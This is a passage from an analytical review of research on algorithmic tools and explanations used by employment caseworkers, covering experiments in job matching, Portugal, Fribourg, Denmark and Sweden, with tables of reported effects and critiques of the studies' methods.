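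People's own reports of how much they rely on advice are a somewhat better guide to whether they follow it, but still a rough one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which isn't about job matching, reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI. Participants tended to report more reliance if they used the explanations more, and less if they used the underlying evidence more. For a caseworker, that evidence would be the CV and the job advert.

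### Real reasons against random ones

In the 2024 experiment by Schellingerhout and colleagues, 30 candidates, recruiters and company representatives each played the part of a jobseeker, a recruiter or an employer and picked the best match from a list of five. They did this twice with the same list, once with real explanations and once with randomised ones, in random order.

The researchers based the right answers on records from the Chinese recruitment site Zhaopin, which have four levels: no interaction, one party looked at the other, the site presented them to each other, and an actual match. The correct choice was whichever of the five options had reached the highest level.

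| Average result | Random explanations | Real explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from 0 to 3 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time to decide, in seconds | 366 | 330 |
| Transparency, from 1 to 10 | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 10 | 6.65 | 7.02 |
| Trust, from 1 to 10 | 6.36 | 6.65 |

With real explanations, people viewed the system slightly more favorably and made slightly worse choices, but none of the differences was statistically significant in any of the three groups. Only seven of the 30 participants changed their choice between rounds, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on decisions.

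The interviews are more informative than the averages. Recruiters and company representatives tended to choose the candidate whose work experience resembled the vacancy. They then read their own reasons into the explanation, describing that experience as the main basis for the system's recommendation even when it had below-average importance in the random explanation.

*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024), a summary of the same research, treats the drop in correctness as a sign that users don't engage with explanations and apply their own reasoning instead. That can't fully account for the drop, because people who ignored both the real and the random explanations would have made the same choices with either. The original paper better explains some of the mistakes. The random explanations spread importance fairly evenly, which left people free to use their own knowledge,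 while the real ones sometimes put great weight on a single argument. One participant compared the thickness of the lines in the diagram and wrongly concluded that the connection to one candidate was much stronger.

So at least some participants followed the explanation, and it led them to a poor choice. This is a risk whenever a model is mediocre, as this one was. A faithful explanation of a bad ranking can persuade people because it is decisive.

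The diagrams also made some arguments against a match look like arguments for it. The weights showed how important a factor was, but not whether it counted for or against the match. A missing qualification could get a weight of 0.9 and look like a great strength. Some participants also assumed the list showed the system's five best matches, when it included weaker ones, so they read every argument as a recommendation.

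The correctness scores may also be misleading because a candidate who didn't interact with a vacancy on the site may never have seen it. A recruiter who picked that vacancy would get no credit, even if it was the best job on the list. Low scores could mean that the participants chose badly, that the interaction records are a poor measure of job fit, or both.

The experiment is more relevant than a survey because it measured decision quality as well as trust, perceived usefulness and perceived transparency. Of the three groups, the recruiters are the most comparable to caseworkers, since they had to match a vacancy with a candidate. They scored 1.80 with random explanations and 1.40 with real ones, and gave the system the lowest trust ratings. Ten recruiters are far too few to show whether experience in matching makes explanations less useful.

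### A better ranking with untested explanations

Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2025) then presented *OKRA*, a new recommender that could avoid one of these misunderstandings. It connects candidates and vacancies through a network of skills, past jobs and other facts, and can produce separate explanations for and against a match. A caseworker could see that Marta's rostering experience supports her match with the dispatcher's post and that a missing qualification counts against it.

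The researchers tested OKRA without users, by measuring how well it ranked vacancies in old data. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when good matches are nearer the top. On private data from a company, OKRA scored 0.77 for its top ten, compared with 0.39 for a language model trained on recruitment texts and 0.20 for a random order. On the Zhaopin data it scored 0.85.

Those results depend on the same kind of incomplete records. In the company's data, some matches count as bad because a person rejected them, but others are random pairs of candidates and vacancies that the researchers labelled as rejections. Most random pairs, such as a nurse and a welding job, are probably bad matches, but some might have worked, and nobody checked. Including obvious mismatches may also make a system look better than it is at the harder task of choosing between two plausible jobs.

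The researchers found a bias that a caseworker would struggle to see. Rural vacancies made up 65.8% of the company's data but only about 60% of OKRA's recommendations. An explanation of why a city job suits Marta wouldn't show her caseworker which village jobs OKRA had left out.

Schellingerhout and colleagues evaluated OKRA's ranking accuracy and regional fairness, but not how its explanations affect trust, understanding or decision quality. They acknowledge that candidates, employers and recruiters have yet to evaluate the explanations.

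Better rankings would still help caseworkers, but would also make it harder for them to improve on the tool's results. Suppose a new tool is right in 85 of 100 cases instead of 70. It and the caseworker are both right in 50, only the tool is right in 35, only she is right in 10, and both are wrong in 5. If she still chooses the right answer in 80% of the cases where only the tool is right and 40% of the cases where only she is right, she ends up with 82 right answers, ten more than before but three fewer than the tool alone. To beat the tool, she would have to get better at recognising when it is wrong, which is what explanations are supposed to help with.

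### When the score is wrong

The most direct test so far suggests that explanations can make people worse at telling good job matches from bad ones. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience selecting staff, to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score, then gave their own score from 0 to 100.

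The algorithm's score was accurate for three of the applicants and 40% too low for the other three. A score counted as accurate if it agreed with the judgement of six graduate students of industrial and organisational psychology. That standard is debatable, since nobody hired the applicants to see how they would do, but a consistent error of 40% should be large enough to notice.

Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features had affected the score: work experience, type of education, final grade, and skills in English and Microsoft Office. When the score was too low, the bars were too low too. In one case, the chart showed that an applicant's final grade had counted strongly against her and that her English had also counted against her, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. The researchers designed the charts so that anyone who compared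 them with the CV would see that something was wrong.

The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. When the scores were too low, participants who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than participants who didn't. The group with charts also rated their own understanding of the algorithm higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58.

The participants trusted the algorithm less when it was wrong, and they moved further away from its scores. They seem to have noticed the errors because the scores didn't match what they expected from the CVs. The charts didn't make that mismatch more noticeable. Perhaps a reason such as "final grade: strongly negative" made a surprising score seem less surprising, even though the reason was false.

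The hotel experiment gave a more favourable result. Explanations helped people accept right advice and did no clear harm when the advice was wrong. An important difference is that its participants had to give their own answer before they saw the program's, whereas Hunsicker and colleagues asked for a single rating after participants had seen the CV, the chart and the score. We can't calculate the two rates for the Hunsicker experiment because nobody recorded what participants would have said on their own.

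The experiment measured both trust and how far people moved away from the wrong scores, so it comes closer than the others to showing whether explanations help people catch a bad match. Experience in selecting staff made no detectable difference to the results, which makes it less likely that caseworkers would be unaffected. A caseworker who knew Marta might do better than someone reading a stranger's CV, at least when the mistake concerned something the two had discussed.

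But the algorithm in the experiment made only one kind of mistake, scoring people too low. A caseworker working from a list of recommended vacancies will mostly see mistakes in the other direction, scores that are too high, because a job scored far too low won't make the list. She would need to notice that the night picker's post scores 0.90 when it should score much lower. People might find inflated scores easier to question, especially when the job is obviously unpleasant, or harder, because the reasons sound like good news.

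## What happened when employment counsellors were given explanations at work?

Participants in the job-matching experiments judged strangers on paper, and nobody's support depended on their answers. A field experiment in Portugal tested explanations on 156 counsellors (the study's term for caseworkers) while they registered real jobseekers. Their tool predicted long-term unemployment rather than suggesting jobs. The explanations made little difference on average, but counsellors did markedly worse when an explanation included one particular factor on which their assessment differed from the model's.

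### The agency, the model and the screen

The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020. The main account of it, *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), describes the agency only as a public employment service in the European Union. The screens are in Portuguese, so it is almost certainly IEFP, Portugal's national employment agency. According to *Predicting long-term unemployment in Portugal*, a DSSG Fellowship page about a related data-science project, IEFP already put everyone who registered into a high, medium or low risk group.

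The agency's rules require counsellors to assess each new jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, which means being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. To help counsellors assess this risk, the researchers trained an XGBoost model, the same kind that the German matching project uses, on past records. A companion paper by Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss*, reports that the model used 95 inputs, of which 89 described the jobseeker and six described the job centre.

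Every counsellor saw the model's probability and its rating of low, medium or high. The agency also required them to look at an older model's rating. In half of the job centres, the screen also had a feature attribution panel, which listed six factors and their effect on the risk. For a high rating, these were the six factors that raised the risk most, so the panel did not show counsellors what counted in the jobseeker's favour. For a low rating, they were the six that lowered the risk most, and for a medium rating, there were three of each.

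The counsellor then kept the rating or replaced it with her own, and scored her confidence in the final decision from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. They treated a high rating as a prediction that the jobseeker would become long-term unemployed, and a medium or low rating as a prediction of the opposite. If a counsellor lowered a rating from high to medium and the jobseeker found work after seven months, the researchers counted her decision as correct.

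For technical reasons, the researchers couldn't assign individual counsellors to the two groups, so they assigned whole job centres at random. Three centres with 79 counsellors got the explanations, and three with 77 counsellors didn't. Within a centre, jobseekers went to whichever counsellor was free. All counsellors attended an information session about the system beforehand.

### The trouble with a degree

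Wan and colleagues wanted to know what happens when an explanation contradicts a counsellor's beliefs. They inferred those beliefs rather than asking about them. Using the centres without explanations, they worked out which characteristics went with a high rating from the model and which made counsellors change that rating.

The model tended to associate a college education with a modestly higher risk, other things being equal. But counsellors tended to lower the risk rating of people with a degree, and no other characteristic was nearly as strongly linked to their changes. They apparently assumed, as most people would, that a degree helps people find work.

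The main analysis covers 5,728 cases with a high rating from the model. The software could work out the six factors for jobseekers in all the centres, even where counsellors never saw them. This let the researchers compare similar jobseekers, all with college education among their six factors, whose counsellors either did or didn't see the list.

When college education wasn't on the list, counsellors with explanations were right 3.5 percentage points less often than counsellors without them (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 6.4). When it was on the list, the gap was 10.4 points wider (roughly 4.5 to 16.3), which in total means about 14 more wrong decisions for every 100 jobseekers.

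A second analysis separates the ratings that counsellors kept from those they lowered. The figures below are sums of the published coefficients and compare counsellors who had explanations with counsellors who made the same choice without them.

| College education among the six factors? | Counsellor's choice | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Change in confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
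|---|---|---|---|
| No | Kept the high rating | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| No | Lowered it | +2.3 | +0.10 |
| Yes | Kept the high rating | −7.3 | +0.17 |
| Yes | Lowered it | −19.2 | −0.06 |

Most of the damage came from lowered ratings. When counsellors lowered a rating with college education on the list, the estimated extra loss was 16.6 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 28, so the harm is fairly clear in this analysis but its size is uncertain.

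The same coefficients suggest that counsellors working without explanations were fairly good at picking out the graduates whose risk the model overstated, so their view of degrees doesn't seem to have been mere prejudice. In the centres without explanations, lowered ratings were right about 27 points more often when college education was among the hidden factors than when it wasn't. In the centres with explanations, that advantage shrank to about 5 points.

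Counsellors elsewhere may have similar knowledge. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appear to have valuable private information. A belief that contradicts the model can be right, so an explanation that provokes an argument about it could in principle improve a decision. Wan and colleagues accept this, but add that an agency can't know in advance whether the argument will make the decision better or worse.

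### How one factor might spoil a decision

Suppose a jobseeker named Inês is 57, has a history degree and left her last job by mutual agreement. The model estimates her risk of long-term unemployment at 72% and rates her as high risk. Her counsellor has to decide whether to keep that rating.

Without an explanation, the counsellor sees only the 72% and the word "high". She may think the rating is too pessimistic for someone with a degree. But she has to find her own reasons for changing it, so she also considers Inês's age, how Inês left her job, and what work Inês said she would accept. Perhaps Inês insists on museum work and there is only one museum in town. The counsellor keeps the high rating.

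With an explanation, she reads a list that includes "age over 56", "left by mutual agreement" and "college education", all marked as raising the risk. The first two don't surprise her, but the third looks like a mistake to her because she has seen many graduates find work quickly. She spends her few minutes on the degree, decides that it should lower the risk, and changes the rating to medium. She hasn't thought about the museum, and she has passed over Inês's age, which was on the same list.

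Wan and colleagues propose that the explanation makes a disagreement conspicuous, so the counsellor shifts her attention from the other factors to the disputed one and gives it too much weight. They also suggest that dealing with the conflict takes mental effort, which leaves less for the rest of the case.

The counsellor's belief about graduates and the model's forecast for Inês may both be correct. Suppose 30% of graduates in general become long-term unemployed, compared with 40% of other people. Among people over 56 who left their jobs by mutual agreement, suppose the figures are 75% for graduates and 65% for everyone else, perhaps because those graduates hold out for jobs like their old ones. The counsellor can't tell from "College education: raises the risk" which group of people it refers to.

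The companion paper adds that counsellors can easily mistake an attribution for a claim about what causes unemployment. An input's share also depends on which overlapping inputs the model has, so adding another input closely related to education could change the share for a degree.

The mechanism can affect only counsellors who argue with the reasons on the screen, and some may simply accept the rating. *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) examines how counsellors in a public employment service viewed and used such a system. It distinguishes detachment, which roughly means leaving a decision to the system, from attachment, which roughly means treating it as one's own. It reports that the expected benefits, such as equal treatment, are complicated to achieve in a real agency. A detached counsellor would probably keep Inês's high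 rating whatever reasons were listed, so she would be right about Inês only by luck.

### More confident, but about what?

The explanations also affected counsellors' confidence. Those who saw college education on the list and kept the high rating anyway were more confident than counsellors without explanations but, if anything, less often right.

In the companion paper, the researchers examined confidence across a wider set of factors. They identified the seven characteristics most strongly associated with counsellors' final ratings, including age, earlier long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy, and counted how many appeared among each jobseeker's six factors. The effect of explanations on confidence was 0.28 points higher when at least four appeared than when none did (standard error 0.04).

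Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already thinks. The emphasis may belong elsewhere, though, because unfamiliar reasons seem to have unsettled counsellors much more than familiar ones reassured them. Explanations with none of the familiar factors lowered confidence by 0.25 points, from an average of 3.88, while those with at least four raised it by only about 0.03.

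Either way, this is a problem if confidence affects who gets help. A counsellor with one free training place and two jobseekers at equally high risk might give it to the one whose list of reasons looked familiar. The companion paper makes this argument about scarce support, but it didn't measure who got support or whether the more confident decisions were more accurate. The seven characteristics are also only a rough guide to the counsellors' beliefs, because the counsellors saw the model's rating before giving their own.

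### Why an earlier report found almost nothing

In an earlier report, *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (2021), Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues found that explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on decision quality. That seems hard to reconcile with a loss of 14 points.

But the 14 points apply to a small group. The six centres had nearly 45,000 registrations during the pilot, and the main analysis covers 5,728 cases, or about 13% of that number. If college education appeared on one in five of the lists for these high ratings, the average loss across them would be about 5.6 points. If explanations made no difference to anyone else, the loss across all registrations would be about 0.7 points, which most people would call negligible. The 2021 report also came out before the researchers collected the final outcomes,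 so it can't have used the same data.

For an agency deciding whether to buy an explanation panel, the average is probably the more useful figure, and there is no sign in it that the panel improved decisions. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), a post on the AI research website AIhub, reports that fraud analysts also made no better decisions with any of three popular explanation methods than with the prediction alone. One of the three was SHAP, the method the Portuguese counsellors had.

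However, graduates at high risk were more likely to get the wrong rating. An agency that had looked only at the overall result would have missed this and concluded that the panel was harmless.

### Could something else explain the result?

The time spent reading explanations might account for the 3.5-point loss when college education wasn't on the list, since six extra lines may have taken time that counsellors needed for the jobseeker. It doesn't easily explain the further 10.4-point loss when it was, because counsellors had six factors to read in either case.

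The two groups of counsellors showed no statistically significant differences in age, education, gender or length of service, but they did differ in how many jobseekers they saw each month (p = 0.04), so an effect of caseload is harder to rule out. A busier counsellor might struggle with a puzzling list even if they could cope with a familiar one.

Differences between local job markets would not by themselves explain why counsellors' decisions to lower ratings and their decisions to keep high ones both got worse. If graduates near the centres with explanations had more trouble finding work, lowered ratings there would be wrong more often even if counsellors did nothing differently, but the high ratings they kept would be right more often. If graduates there found work more easily, the opposite would happen. The drop for the kept ratings is uncertain enough, though, that local differences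 could still have played some part.

The pandemic also began partway through the experiment. It affected both groups, so it can't explain the difference by itself. But it may have changed how useful a degree was, so the result might not hold in an ordinary year.

Distrust is a more serious alternative to the attention theory. The counsellor may have kept paying attention to Inês's age and her hopes of museum work, but decided that a model which counts a degree against someone isn't worth listening to. If she had stopped trusting the model altogether, the loss should have extended to jobseekers whose lists didn't include college education, but it was much smaller for them. If she distrusted only the rating in front of her, however, the results would look the same as under the attention theory.

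Knowing how often counsellors lowered ratings would help to separate the two theories. Suppose a counsellor without explanations lowers the ratings of 10 graduates out of 50, choosing those with the best prospects. If distrust makes a colleague with explanations lower 20, the extra ten will have weaker prospects and more of them will stay unemployed. The colleague's lowered ratings will then be less accurate on average, even if the first ten were chosen equally well. If attention is the problem, the colleague might still lower ten, but choose the wrong ten. Neither of the two papers by Wan and colleagues reports how often each group lowered ratings, and nobody measured where the counsellors looked or how long they spent on each factor.

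The other serious worry is that the result is due to chance. The published standard errors make this look very unlikely (p < 0.001 for the 10.4-point effect), but the main paper mentions no adjustment for counsellors in the same centre sharing managers, colleagues and local employers. One respected supervisor who told her staff that graduates always find work could affect hundreds of decisions at once.

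The experiment divided only six centres into two groups of three, which can be done in 20 ways. Even if the actual division produced the largest loss of all 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20. A test based on the centres therefore couldn't give a p-value below 0.05, let alone one near 0.001, however many jobseekers registered. The result also depends on a single factor, which the researchers found by searching data from the same centres that later served as the comparison group.

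The experiment is good evidence that explanations don't automatically improve counsellors' decisions. It gives reasonable but weaker evidence that a disputed factor made decisions worse, and very little evidence about whether misplaced attention was the reason.

A better test would vary the explanation from one jobseeker to the next. Whenever college education belonged on the list, the software could randomly omit it half the time and show the seventh factor instead. Counsellors would have the same amount to read either way, and every centre would contribute cases to both groups. Recording how often counsellors lowered the rating, and how long they took, would help distinguish distrust from misplaced attention.

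Nobody appears to have published such a test, or a replication of the original with working counsellors, in 2025 or 2026. There is little research on explanations in employment services, and *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of AI in these services, names the 2021 report as one of the few exceptions. The closest recent result is the 2026 experiment with applicants for an insurance job, in which false reasons kept people closer to scores that were too low. In Portugal, the problems came mostly from counsellors departing from the model's rating. Explanations may therefore lead people to rely too much on a model when the reasons sound plausible, and to override it badly when they don't.

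### Would the same thing happen with a suggested job?

Marta's caseworker could disagree with a factor the matching tool lists. Suppose the tool recommends the night picker's post and gives "eleven years of night work" as a point in its favour, but the caseworker thinks those years are a good reason to look for something else.

The disagreement probably helps here because it makes the caseworker ask Marta about the hours, and Marta can answer. The caseworker can also check the advert. The Portuguese counsellors received no feedback on whether their earlier ratings had been right, but a caseworker who puts Marta forward for a job may hear from the employer within weeks.

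A caseworker who is able to check a recommendation may still check the wrong thing. Suppose the tool recommends the dispatcher's post but lists "eleven years with one employer" as a point against it. The caseworker thinks that staying so long shows loyalty, so she rings the haulage firm, and the manager agrees. Satisfied, she puts Marta forward without noticing that the post requires a certificate Marta lacks. The referral is poor even though she was right about Marta's long service.

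The risk is greater with a forecast such as the German prototype's. If that tool counted Marta's age against her for freight-office work, her caseworker could not tell from any single advert whether it was right, and would be in much the same position as the Portuguese counsellor with Inês.

So misplaced attention could affect job matching too, but we shouldn't assume the loss would also be 14 points. I expect the harm to be smaller where the caseworker can look up the disputed fact, and similar where she can only weigh the model's recommendation against her own experience.

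## How do caseworkers act once they see an algorithm's output?

The Portuguese experiment couldn't show how the model's rating affected counsellors' work, because all of them saw it. An older experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg hid the software's forecast from caseworkers in half of the cases, so it could show the effect. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, found that caseworkers responded to the forecasts in roughly the opposite way to what the canton wanted.

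### Extra meetings for the easy cases

The Fribourg profiling tool forecast how many days a newly registered jobseeker would take to find work, so that caseworkers could spot people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. At the first meeting, the caseworker filled in a questionnaire about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and salary expectations, and gave her own estimate of how long the search would take. The software combined her answers with administrative records to make a forecast for everyone, but showed it, on a coloured "barometer", for only a random half of the cases.

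The sample covers 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers who registered between October 2013 and February 2014. Each caseworker had some cases with a forecast and some without, so differences in how much individual caseworkers trusted the tool can't explain the results.

About three months later the caseworkers estimated the duration again, though only 1,174 cases have both estimates. Seeing the forecast made little difference unless it was short. When caseworkers had seen a forecast of 90 days or less, they cut their own estimate by about 24 days more than when the software hid such a forecast, but the margin of error is wide. By then they had also had three months to watch the jobseeker's search, which probably removed much of the forecast's influence.

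Arni and Körtner looked at whether caseworkers held a second meeting within 30 days, assigned a programme, demanded more applications, or imposed a sanction. Displaying the forecast had a clear effect only on second meetings. The table shows the effects in percentage points, calculated by adding up the published coefficients.

| Forecast | Second meeting within 30 days | In work within 3 months | In work within 12 months |
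|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| More than 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

The extra meetings went to people whom the tool expected to find work soon, and those people did find work sooner. The official guidelines called for fewer meetings with the most employable jobseekers (at least one every two months) than with those who had some obstacles (one or two a month). By 12 months, the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance. Jobseekers with short forecasts seem to have lowered the wage they would accept, but they earned no less afterwards.

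The forecasts were poor predictors of how long people stayed unemployed. They explained less than 1% of the variation, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. When the software hid the forecasts, people with short forecasts were no more likely to find work within three months than people with medium ones. The jobseekers who got the extra meetings were therefore not much easier to place than anyone else, even though the tool had labelled them as easier to place.

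The result is less harmful than it sounds, because the tool couldn't identify the neediest people, so caseworkers can hardly have neglected them by following it. But if caseworkers responded the same way to an accurate forecast, their attention would go to the people who needed it least.

### A forecast as a deadline

An obvious explanation is that caseworkers prefer easy cases, which economists call cream-skimming. Switzerland rates its employment offices on an index weighted 50% on days of benefit paid, 20% on long-term unemployment, 20% on people who exhaust their benefits, and 10% on people who come back. Supervisors discuss such figures with caseworkers, who might improve them by concentrating on people who need only a little help.

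The caseworkers' first estimates offer some evidence that they didn't simply prefer easy cases anyway. Without a forecast, they didn't hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to leave quickly. A preference for easy cases showed up only when the forecast was on the screen.

Arni and Körtner think the reason is that caseworkers fear being blamed. When a jobseeker is still out of work after nine months, a supervisor can't easily tell whether the case was hard or the caseworker neglected it. If the file contains a forecast of 60 days' unemployment, neglect looks more likely. A short forecast therefore puts pressure on the caseworker to find the jobseeker work in that time, while a long one gives the caseworker an excuse if the jobseeker stays unemployed.

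In their model, the caseworker chooses an amount of effort *e* between 0 and 1 to get the highest value of:

payoff = −α × b(1 − e) − (β/2) × e² − γ × [1 if b(1 − e) > κp, otherwise 0]

Here *b* is the number of days she expects the search to take without extra effort, and *p* is the forecast. The first term is her loss from a long search, and the second is her loss from effort. The third is the blame, γ, which she incurs if the expected duration exceeds the deadline κp, where κ measures how lenient the supervisor is. To avoid blame, her effort must be at least 1 − κp/b.

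Suppose a caseworker expects 100 days and her supervisor treats the forecast itself as the deadline (κ = 1). A forecast of 80 days requires an effort of 0.2, and a forecast of 60 days requires 0.4. A forecast of 100 days or more requires no extra effort. But if she expects 300 days and the forecast is 60, she would need an effort of 0.8. Because the burden of effort rises with its square, this is four times the burden of 0.4, and she may decide to take the blame instead.

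Real searches also depend on luck, so Arni and Körtner add a second version in which effort only improves the odds of meeting the deadline. In this version too, effort helps most when the deadline is tight but within reach. The response should therefore be strongest when the forecast is short and the caseworker also expects a short search. The next table shows how displaying the forecast affected early meetings, as before in percentage points and from summed coefficients.

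| Forecast | Caseworker expects 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or less | +12.9 | 0.0 | +5.9 |
| 91 to 180 days | +5.5 | −7.0 | −2.2 |
| More than 180 days | −3.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

The largest effect is where the model predicts it, but other results in the table fit less well. A short forecast had no effect when the caseworker expected a medium search and some effect when she expected a long one, although these estimates are noisy. When the caseworker's expectation and the forecast were both medium, meetings fell by a statistically significant 7 points. Fear of blame gives caseworkers a reason to do more, so it can't easily explain this drop.

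Cream-skimming can't be fully ruled out either. A caseworker might not act on her hunch that a case is easy until a matching forecast seems to confirm it. She would do this even if no supervisor saw the forecast. The model assumes that supervisors do see it, and the experiment didn't vary whether they did.

### Less certain, even when the software agrees

In *Decision-Support Systems at the Frontline*, Petersen ran a survey experiment with 772 caseworkers in 39 Danish unemployment agencies. Seeing an algorithm's output changed how caseworkers assessed clients and what they said they would do for them. The effects depended on whether the client's case was simple or complex.

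The output also made caseworkers less certain of their own assessments in most cases, even when it confirmed them. This could be sensible. Suppose a caseworker is 90% sure that a client will find work by the summer, and the software puts the chance at 65%. Both estimates make it likely that the client will find work, but the lower one gives her a good reason to be less sure.

A caseworker who planned to leave a client to search alone may still do so after seeing the algorithm's output, but with more doubt. A manager who looked only at decisions would not see that doubt. In Fribourg, caseworkers' behaviour changed most when the forecast agreed with their own view, so agreement can matter even when it doesn't change anyone's opinion.

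### What the Swedish tool recommends

Fribourg's tool gave caseworkers a forecast and let them decide what to do with it, whereas Sweden's recommends what to do. In *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) describe the first version of the Swedish tool, which the employment service used to decide who should enter Prepare and Match, a programme in which private providers train and guide jobseekers.

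A neural network trained on 1.1 million past profiles estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. It uses age, gender, education, previous unemployment and facts about the jobseeker's postal area, such as income and unemployment levels. The software then combines this estimate with how long the person has currently been unemployed and sorts jobseekers into three groups. Those closest to the job market search on their own, the middle group is offered Prepare and Match, and those furthest away get a closer investigation and more intensive support. Under the settings of December 2021, someone with an estimated 50% chance who had been out of work for 500 days belonged in the middle group.

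The caseworker sees the recommendation and a ranked list of the ten most important factors, but not the estimated chance. Berman and colleagues give the example of two long-term unemployed people with chances of 5% and 45%. Both count as too far from the job market, although the second narrowly missed the programme. A caseworker who could see the estimated chances would know which recommendation to question.

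The rules also make some overrides harder than others. Under the guidelines, caseworkers should follow the tool in most cases. To give Prepare and Match to someone the tool has turned down, they must contact a special working group.

The agency found that the tool classified 68% of past cases correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Classifying everyone as needing support would have been correct in 82% of cases, because most registered jobseekers don't find work within six months. But that would be useless for deciding who gets a limited number of places, so overall accuracy is a poor guide here.

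### What happened when Swedish caseworkers disagreed

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) studied 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting without knowing whom they will meet, so chance largely determines which caseworker they get. The caseworker decides whether the jobseeker searches for work alone or enters a programme, and other people provide the support. If one caseworker's jobseekers do better than another's, the caseworkers' decisions are therefore probably the reason.

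Caseworkers departed from the tool's recommendation in 13.5% of cases. This low rate does not necessarily show heavy reliance on the tool. The tool recommended that about 91% of people search alone, and caseworkers left about 87% to do so, so the two would usually agree even if caseworkers ignored the tool. A caseworker who did ignore it and sent the same share of people to programmes at random would have disagreed with it only about 20% of the time.

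Caseworkers left the jobseeker to search alone in 53.7% of cases where the tool recommended a programme, but chose a programme in only 9.3% of cases where it recommended searching alone. Some of the 53.7% may not be real overrides, because Rambjer had to infer many decisions from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months.

A caseworker can have a good reason to override even a perfect forecast. Suppose a course would raise Anna's chance of finding work from 20% to 25%, and Björn's from 50% to 65%. The tool predicts only how people would do without the course, so it picks Anna, who needs help more. A caseworker who wants as many people as possible in work should pick Björn, because the course would help him more. The Swedish service aims both to help those most in need and to get as many people as possible into work, so Rambjer measured both.

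To assess need, she looked at the people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone. If caseworkers choose well, a large share of those people will find jobs. It is hard to work out how the tool's choices would have done, because nobody knows how people who entered a programme would have managed without one.

Her solution uses the differences between caseworkers. Suppose that, among jobseekers above a certain score, some caseworkers left 80% to search alone, and 62% of those found work. Other caseworkers left 90% to search alone, and 60% of those found work. Extending this trend in a straight line to 100% gives an estimate that 58% of the whole group would have found work alone. This works because jobseekers were assigned to caseworkers at random, but it depends on the trend continuing beyond 90%.

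By this measure the caseworkers chose worse than the tool. Among the people they left to search alone, the share in full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than if they had followed the tool's ranking for the same number of people. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the tool. About 71% did better than random choice, and the average caseworker beat it by 0.5 points. (One sentence in the paper says that caseworkers did worse than random, but its table and the other figures show the opposite.)

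The agency's rules weakened the tool's results nearly as much as the caseworkers did. The agency set different cut-offs depending on how long people had been unemployed, which shifted places towards those who had been out of work longer. The tool's raw score beat random choice by 2.8 points, but the version with the cut-offs beat it by only 1.8.

Total employment fell as the number of overrides rose. If caseworkers had been giving up some accuracy about need to help people like Björn, it should have risen. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate was associated with about 14 fewer people per 1,000 in full-time work after six months, and with earnings about 3% lower. After 12 months, the loss in employment was about half as large and could be due to chance. Programmes take up people's time at first, and their benefits may come later, so a longer follow-up could show a different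 result.

Overrides also changed who got help. The tool recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. By Rambjer's measure, this gap was wider than the two groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it to 15.3% versus 12.7%, almost entirely by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. Employment then fell slightly among the Swedish-born, with no clear change among immigrants, at least in the first year.

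### Some overrides were better than others

Swedish caseworkers had to give a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, which private providers deliver. Rambjer grouped the people left to search alone by the caseworker's reason and compared their outcomes with a benchmark of 55.6%, the share of all jobseekers who would be expected to find full-time work within six months without a programme.

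| Reason for the override | Jobseekers | Difference from the benchmark, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work, or a job starting soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Caseworker thinks the person will find work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already getting help from a transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

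A tool that relies on register data can miss, for example, that someone has a job starting next month, which a caseworker can learn by asking one question. Caseworkers were also fairly good at judging that someone would find work, though most of these judgments were about people they could talk to at a longer follow-up meeting, and having to justify the decision may have made them more careful.

The other three reasons aren't predictions. A caseworker who respects a jobseeker's wish to stay out of a programme may know that he'll struggle to find work. Rambjer's first measure counts this decision as a poor choice. It is a poor way to target support, but it doesn't mean the caseworker misjudged the jobseeker's prospects. Counting such decisions as poor is probably part of why caseworkers look worse than the tool overall.

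Caseworkers who outperformed the tool overrode it less often than those who didn't. The two groups had similar wages and time in the job.

### Who predicts better?

Differences between the tools partly explain why caseworkers predicted better than their tool in Fribourg but chose worse than theirs in Sweden. Fribourg's tool had about 250 inputs, split jobseekers among 12 separate models, and was trained on only five months of cases, many of them unfinished, so it had probably picked up a lot of noise. The Swedish network had ten years of data.

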